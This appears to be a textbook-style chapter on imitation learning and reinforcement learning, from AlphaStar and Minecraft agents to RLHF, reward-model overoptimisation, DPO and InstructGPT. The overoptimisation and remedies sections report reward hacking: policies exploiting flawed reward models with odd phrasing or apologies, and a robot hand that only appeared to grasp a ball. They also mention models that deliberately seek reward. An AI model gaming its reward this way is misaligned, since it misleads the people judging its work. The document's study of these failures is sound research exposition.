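On the official online ladder, the imitators had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players, even though they had never received a reward for winning. But the replays they learned from included only players rated at least 3,500, and the players in the fine-tuning set were rated at least 2,500 points above the imitators. Under the ladder's rating model, a player that far behind would win fewer than one game in 100,000. Two likely reasons for the gap are compounding errors and training data that came mostly from much weaker players than those in the fine-tuning set.

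### AlphaStar: the league

Reinforcement learning started from these imitators. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the match.

The exploration problem is severe in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but they only help if the agent takes a long series of correct actions to build them and use them well. An agent that tries aircraft clumsily will lose more often, so RL will train it to stop trying them.

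DeepMind used the human data in three ways to prevent this. Every agent started with the imitator's weights. Throughout training, the agent received a KL penalty when its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's, which kept it trying things that people do. In some matches, it also received a summary of the strategy from a human game and earned extra reward for following it. The program measured how closely the agent did so by the edit distance between its build order and the human's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

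The agents also needed good opponents. Strategies in StarCraft can work like rock, paper, scissors, so an agent that plays only against its latest self may go round in circles, forgetting how to beat strategies it has already seen. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of past agents in a league and chose opponents from it. The chance that agent A would face opponent B was proportional to

(1 − probability that A beats B)^p

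If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it will play them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its matches, so it practices mostly against the opponent it beats least often.

The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make strong, spent half of their matches on opponents chosen this way and at least 35% playing against themselves. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, some by playing against just the main agents and others by playing against the whole league. Once an exploiter had succeeded or run out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league, and the exploiter often started again from the imitator's weights. These restarts kept bringing human play back into the league long after training began. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

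| Race | Ladder rating after imitation | Ladder rating after league training |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. Only the Protoss agent's rating passed 6,200, so RL brought AlphaStar no further than about the level of the best players it had imitated. The final ratings are based largely on 30 further games per race, played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

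### What the human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested which uses of human data mattered by training agents without some of those uses. They reported the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. On this scale, a player that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
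| RL from the imitator's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy summaries | 1,540 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent, for comparison | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent, for comparison | 603 |

Without human data, RL produced an agent weaker than the game's very easy opponent. When RL started from the imitator, it added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved, and the KL penalty added another 380. An agent that starts with human habits can lose them quickly during training, including ones it would need later, and the penalty slows that loss. So the human data seem to have been at least as useful for keeping the agent's play close to human play as for giving it a starting point.

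The researchers added the three ingredients in a fixed order, so the table can't show what the penalty would do for an agent with random starting weights. The set-up was also much simpler than the real one. It used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and it left out the exploiters. (Adding them to the best version raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,824, so the league mattered too.)

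The bigger limitation is that each of these runs lasted only 10¹⁰ steps. At the full system's reported learning speed of about 50,000 steps a second, that is a little over two days of training, or about 5% of the 44-day run. The ablation is therefore good evidence that human data make learning much faster, but weak evidence that an agent without them could never catch up.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, reinforcement learning turned out to work without imitating humans first. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero as a version that skipped the thousands of amateur and professional games its predecessors had learned from. It began with random moves and played only against itself. Silver and colleagues report that after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

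DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. Human data would have looked indispensable if the test had stopped after 5% of the three-day run, as the AlphaStar comparison did. That would have been at about the fourth hour, and at three hours AlphaGo Zero was still capturing stones like a beginner.

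AlphaGo Zero could do without human demonstrators because it had another one. For each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to guide the search. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen by itself, and DeepMind trained the network to copy them. Leaving out a small term that discourages large weights, the loss was

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) · log p(a)

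Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, q(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The second part is the behaviour cloning loss, with the search as the demonstrator. As the network improved, the search improved too and produced better demonstrations for the network to imitate. Even at the end, the search played far better than the network alone. With a longer run and a larger network, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without search was rated 3,055.

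AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human data. It had a rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. This fits the suggestion by Silver and colleagues that expert data can limit performance. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

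Go suits this method unusually well. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to simulate perfectly, so searching ahead is reliable. Every game also ends with a winner within a fixed number of moves, so even random play gives RL something to learn from at the start. StarCraft has hidden information and no simple model to search with, and a game between two random players would probably never produce a winner.

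### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five challenges the lesson of AlphaStar more strongly, because its game, Dota 2, is much more like StarCraft. Two teams of five fight in real time with partial information. OpenAI trained its agents through self-play, without human games. According to the credits in Chan, Farhi and colleagues (2019), *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team first built an agent for one-against-one matches and later expanded the system to five-against-five. OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents.

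OpenAI's engineers supplied human knowledge in other ways. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the engineers wrote the rewards by hand and programmed parts of the agents' behaviour directly. The engineers also simplified some rules and restricted the choice of characters. A hand-written reward can give an agent credit for useful steps long before it can win a match, much as partial credit rescued the mathematics model in Clay and colleagues' experiment. So recorded games are not essential even in a long, complicated game with hidden information, as long as people can break the goal into steps that a beginner can sometimes achieve.

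### Minecraft: imitation from video

Often nobody has recorded the demonstrators' actions. Hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft videos are available online, for example, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to use these videos anyway.

They paid contractors to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. If a menu opens, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have worked nearly as well.

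Baker and colleagues used this model to label about 70,000 hours of video, then trained a network of 500 million parameters on the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning. The network learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt and make simple items, but it wasn't a strong player. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. A second round of cloning, on videos of the opening minutes of a game, raised the network's rate by a factor of 2.5.

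The researchers then used RL to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a skilled person more than 20. They rewarded it for each item along the way, from logs to diamonds.

| Training before RL | Result of RL |
|---|---|
| None | Almost no reward; the agent never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Cloning on all the video | The agent mined iron ore and made furnaces, but did not smelt iron |
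| Cloning on all the video, then on early-game video | The agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Both rounds of cloning, but no KL penalty during RL | Progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal. People were still better at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of episodes.

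The KL penalty seems to have worked for the same reason as in AlphaStar. The imitator was trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it may have had some ability to do it, but it wouldn't reach a furnace with iron ore until it had learned many other things through RL. Without the penalty, training on the early steps probably erased the later skills before the agent could use them, which Baker and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting.

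An imitator that scored higher before RL wasn't necessarily a better starting point for it either. Cloning contractors as they built houses had increased the number of crafting tables made by a factor of 213, far more than cloning early-game videos did. But in preliminary experiments, RL did better when it started from the model trained on early-game videos.

### When imitation is needed

VPT also shows a case where OpenAI Five's alternative does not work. Baker and colleagues divided the goal into steps and rewarded each one, but RL from random weights still failed. The agent had almost no chance of completing even the first step, collecting a log, so it earned no reward to learn from. Collecting a log requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive frames. An agent with a 50% chance of pressing the button on each frame would do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

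This obstacle came partly from OpenAI's decision to give its agent the same mouse and keyboard controls a person uses. Other researchers had trained Minecraft agents with simpler controls, and those agents found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes. Whether a task needs imitation therefore depends on the interface and the reward as well as the task itself.

Imitation is necessary when an untrained agent has almost no chance of earning its first reward and the developers have no other way to make that reward easier to earn. Self-play and search made it easier in Go, and hand-written rewards helped considerably in Dota 2. AlphaStar received a reward only at the end of the match, and random play could not earn VPT's rewards, so both relied on human examples. It is less certain that AlphaStar needed them, since nobody reported a full 44-day run without human data.

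A second reason to imitate people is that the agent will have to interact with them. An agent trained only against copies of itself may never encounter the strategies that people favour, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar on human data partly to prepare it for likely human opponents. This matters less in Go, where an unusual move is good if it wins.

Both reasons apply especially strongly to language. A policy that picks at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token sentence once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, and an answer is of little use if it is in a private language that people can't read. Pretraining on human text solves both problems. But whereas a program can compute a reward from the rules of Go, StarCraft or Minecraft, no such rules exist for judging whether one explanation of photosynthesis is better than another.

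## Turning human comparisons into a reward

A person who couldn't write rules for a good explanation of photosynthesis can usually pick the better of two explanations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a reward. People compare a model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

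The reward model saves human labour. Learning a game by RL can take thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to judge less than 1% of what their agents did and used a reward model to score all of it.

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, were motivated partly by safety. If a designer writes a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, an agent may find a way to earn it without doing what the designer wanted. They saw this problem as one source of the worry that powerful AI systems would pursue the wrong objectives. They wanted a method that needed people only to recognise good behaviour, not to demonstrate it or define it in code.

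### Why people compare instead of scoring

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking labellers for marks out of ten but gave up. Marks seem more informative than a choice between two outputs, which carries at most one bit, but careful labellers often used the scale differently. If most marks were 7s and 8s, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The marks also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the model's changing output.

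Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. On simulated robots, where the size of the reward varied a lot, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict the exact true reward. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of training was consistently better.

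### The reward model's loss

For language, the reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for the whole answer. Training assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(preferred over rejected) = σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

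This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, and Elo ratings work the same way. A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Suppose a labeller prefers an answer that the reward model scores at 1.5 to one that it scores at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives this choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31.

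| r(preferred) − r(rejected) | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push on the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to each score, which is 1 minus the predicted probability. Training therefore changes the scores most where the model was confidently wrong.

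Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and developers have to choose a zero point. A single scale also can't represent circular preferences, as when a group of labellers prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula treats mistakes as almost impossible when one option is far better, but people still make them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time.

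### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds and asked which was better. Each choice took three to five seconds. The agent kept training while the contractors answered, and the reward model kept learning from clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary RL with the same kind of algorithm, because the agent rarely overtook other cars by chance and labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

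The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

Preferences did not solve the exploration problem, since people can only compare what the agent actually does. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore first trained agents to imitate an expert's games, then used up to 6,800 comparisons to train a reward model for RL. On two of their nine games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone produced no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The combination beat pure imitation on seven games.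 On Pong and Enduro it also outscored the expert it had learned from, which perfect imitation could not do, though this expert was relatively weak at Enduro.

A program that read the game's score made most of these comparisons. Comparisons by real people worked about as well on most games but clearly worse on three. Some people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed somewhere promising, but this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

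### Stories and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage from a novel and chose the happiest or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

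The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 labels, people preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and labellers still slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the model's summary. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

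Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four options, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40%. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed somewhat from what the researchers intended.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this by managing the labelling better. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. Labellers and researchers now agreed on 77% of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

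Their 1.3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on human-written summaries and then trained with feedback. People preferred its summaries to the original posters' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was only fine-tuned. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the feedback models' scores by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

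The experiment favours human feedback in one respect, because labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend as long writing good summaries for the other model to imitate. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback improves a model, but it doesn't establish that labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

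Stiennon and colleagues said long-term safety was part of their motivation too. An invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more serious mistakes. They also warned that the same technique could train a model to manipulate people. OpenAI later used this method, with far more varied requests, to build InstructGPT.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

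A reward model is only reliable on outputs similar to those it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The policy π then has to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π_ref is the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

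Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The reference model gives the three answers from earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, giving 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

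| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. As the penalty weakens, the best policy shifts nearly all the probability to the answer with the highest reward. The reference probabilities also limit what RL can achieve. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. If the reference model gives an answer a chance of one in a million, that answer's reward must exceed the others' by about 14β, where β is the strength of the penalty, before the best policy chooses it half the time.

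The formula describes the ideal result, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy on a small test problem and found that RL still fell well short of it after two million attempts, though more training closed most of the gap.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. DPO replaces r(y) in the reward-model loss with β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). It can leave out the other term in r(y), β · log Z, because that term is the same for both answers and cancels. Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or RL.

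### Best-of-n

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n, or rejection sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This method is simple and needs no further training, but each final answer takes n times as much computation to produce.

Best-of-n still changes the distribution of answers, and one can compute by how much. Rank every possible answer by reward, and let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given one. Choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n · u^(n−1), as long as ties are rare. The average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers is the KL distance from the reference:

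KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because each doubling of n eventually adds only log 2, or 0.69. RL moves the policy much further from the reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-n and RL reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good, but the RL policy had moved further. OpenAI compared the two methods again in WebGPT.

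### Overoptimisation

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen when they trained policies against an early reward model using weaker and weaker KL penalties. People's ratings of the summaries rose at first and then fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the most heavily trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts used many of the same odd phrases.

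To measure the effect precisely would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results well:

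best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

RL: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for RL, and the constants a and b differ between the methods. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n (values invented for illustration), the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL distance of 4 and corresponds to n of about 150. When n reaches about 22,000, the gold score has fallen to 0.75, although the proxy score is still rising.

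Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after those results were known.

Two kinds of error explain the shape. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise of equal variance. Choosing high scores then selects for luck as much as for quality, so only half of any apparent gain is real. Random noise alone would never make quality fall, though. The decline requires the proxy to be systematically wrong about unfamiliar outputs. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length stops helping. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had a bias toward length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of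 the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the policy larger made little difference, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL distance.

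The KL penalty stopped the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it, so the penalty acted like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings. It doesn't contradict the penalty's large benefit in AlphaStar and Minecraft, where the reward was reliable and the danger was losing human skills, because here the problem was the reward itself.

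Human labels can fail to reflect what people want. For example, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this second source of error because they use a gold model in place of people. They also don't cover models that deliberately seek reward, which the policies of 2022 were too weak to do.

### Remedies and later findings

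The oldest remedy is to keep collecting human feedback during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models, and in three games the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When feedback continued throughout training, labellers could mark down a new trick as soon as it became common, and no lasting failures of this kind appeared. Gao and colleagues' RL curve implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the gold score, but they did not test this.

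Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for RL also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold score. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model but did not prevent quality from declining.

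Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, and the largest achievable gain grows as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL distance allowed. Moving further than about log M therefore gains nothing, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide the choice. The rule also implies that data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

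They tested the part about data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. When the labels had no noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score that best-of-n reached, and the trend held when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted almost equally well. The general finding that returns diminish steeply therefore seems safer than the exact formula. As in Gao and colleagues' work, no people were involved.

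Other researchers have tried to make the reward itself harder to exploit by combining several reward models or lowering the score where the estimate is uncertain. A review by Aouad and colleagues concludes that both methods can reduce the damage. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this. The paper proposes feeding the policy's internal activations to the reward model during training so that the reward can adapt as the policy changes. The activations looked different for exploitative and normal answers, but the comparison shown used only eight of each.

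The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for combining limits on drift with changes to the reward. Optimising less doesn't fix a bad reward, and a reshaped reward can still fail if the policy is optimised hard enough against it. This fits the earlier experiments, in which better reward models delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

### Agents in virtual worlds

Between 2020 and 2022, Josh Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional playroom with furniture and toys, first by imitation and then with human feedback. The agents saw the room through a virtual camera, moved about, handled objects and exchanged messages with people. A program can check whether an agent has followed a few instructions, such as "lift the red ball", but not most of what a person might ask for in conversation.

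The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing together, with one giving instructions or asking questions and the other responding, and trained agents to imitate them. By 2021 an agent trained through imitation and self-supervised learning, which takes its targets from the data itself, succeeded in 75% of its interactions with cooperative people. In 2022 the researchers added feedback from people who watched recordings of agents and marked when an agent moved towards or away from its goal. A mark of progress counted as a preference for that moment over an earlier one in the same recording, so they could apply the Bradley–Terry loss to two points in one episode instead of two episodes with different instructions. RL on the resulting reward model improved the agents on every measure the team used, including people's judgments during live interactions.

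Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) followed the training procedure for language models more closely in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, which used the Xbox game Bleeding Edge. Each match begins on a small island with three jump pads that launch players into the main arena. They wanted an agent that always chose one particular pad, seeing only the screen image and acting only through the controls of a normal gamepad.

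A transformer of 103 million parameters, pretrained to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, reached a pad in 56% of attempts, while random actions never did. Fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%. An agent trained on those 300 runs alone reached a pad about 80% of the time and was worse at recovering when it went off course, the weakness that theories of imitation predict.

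The fine-tuned agent still used all three pads, as the people in its data had. Jelley and colleagues then ranked its attempts, placing those that reached the chosen pad above the rest and faster ones above slower ones, and trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. When the reward model reused what the agent had learned about the game's images, it needed about 100 comparisons to predict more than 90% of new preferences correctly. A version that started from random features did worse with every amount of data. RL against the reward model then taught the agent to go to the chosen pad consistently.

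The task was simple, and a fixed rule, not people, supplied the preferences. The experiment is good evidence that the stages work together outside language, but it avoids the difficulty Ziegler and colleagues had in getting people to reward what the researchers wanted.

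## Training models to follow instructions: InstructGPT and ChatGPT

When given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further with human feedback, wrote the story.

### Collecting the data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It screened candidates with a test that measured, among other things, how well they answered sensitive requests and how often they agreed with the researchers about which of several answers was best.

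Most of the requests came from customers who were trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT. The contractors wrote the first instructions used to train that version themselves, because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Nearly half of the requests in the reward-model data asked for a new piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the data was in English.

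| Stage | Training prompts | Main source of the prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 12,725 | Contractors (89%) | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Customers (80%) | A ranking of 4 to 9 of the models' answers |
| RL | 31,144 | Customers (100%) | Nothing |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, but each answer then appeared in up to eight separate training steps, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same step solved this and took less computation. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a policy with 175 billion, because larger reward models took more computation and were sometimes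 unstable.

The SFT models' loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, which is usually a sign to stop training. But labellers preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer, so OpenAI continued for 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the best version. The loss penalises even a good answer if it differs a lot from the one the contractor wrote.

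### One objective with three signals

In the last stage, the policy π maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z)

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's own answer to it, and z is a passage from the text OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues call the method PPO-ptx. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the RL algorithm, and "ptx" refers to the added pretraining text. PPO limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. Here it does this by removing the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its value when the policy generated the answer.

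The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. OpenAI shifted the scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average zero, so a positive score means that an answer scored higher than the average demonstration.

The second term is a KL penalty, with β = 0.02, for diverging from the model trained on demonstrations (the SFT model). Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, each twice as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. The penalty is 0.02 × 50 × ln 2, or about 0.69. To offset this, the answer must score 0.69 higher than one whose probability hasn't changed. Under the reward model, that gap corresponds to a two-in-three chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

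The third term is ordinary next-token prediction, with a weight γ of 27.8. For every answer the policy generated, it also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text. The formula combines a reward from human comparisons, a term that keeps the policy close to human demonstrations, and the original pretraining objective. RL training used 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt.

### What each stage added

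Labellers compared the models on requests from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT did better still against opponents of its own size:

| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
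| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT only | 73% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |

Two of the researchers chose the prompt in the last row through a small contest, in which each spent an hour looking for the best way to prompt GPT-3 to follow instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the SFT model. PPO ranked highest, with or without the pretraining text, followed by SFT, prompted GPT-3 and GPT-3. The order of SFT and prompted GPT-3 seems less certain, because InstructGPT beat both about equally often in head-to-head comparisons. Training on demonstrations may have improved GPT-3 only slightly more than a good prompt did. The gain from RL is much clearer, though part of it could come from a different starting point. RL began with a version of GPT-3 trained for two passes through the demonstrations, mixed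 with some pretraining text, while the SFT model in the comparison was trained for 16 passes without that text.

FLAN and T0 are large collections of existing language-processing tests, rewritten as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, roughly 80 times the number of demonstrations it had, but both models still lost to the SFT model about 70% of the time. The collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and questions with short answers. Such tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

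InstructGPT also made up facts less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarisation, 21% of its answers contained invented information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, an automatic judge found 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative. SFT raised this only to 27%, while RL without the pretraining text raised it to 75%. Penalising the model's own bad answers evidently did much more to stop it from repeating falsehoods than having it imitate good answers.

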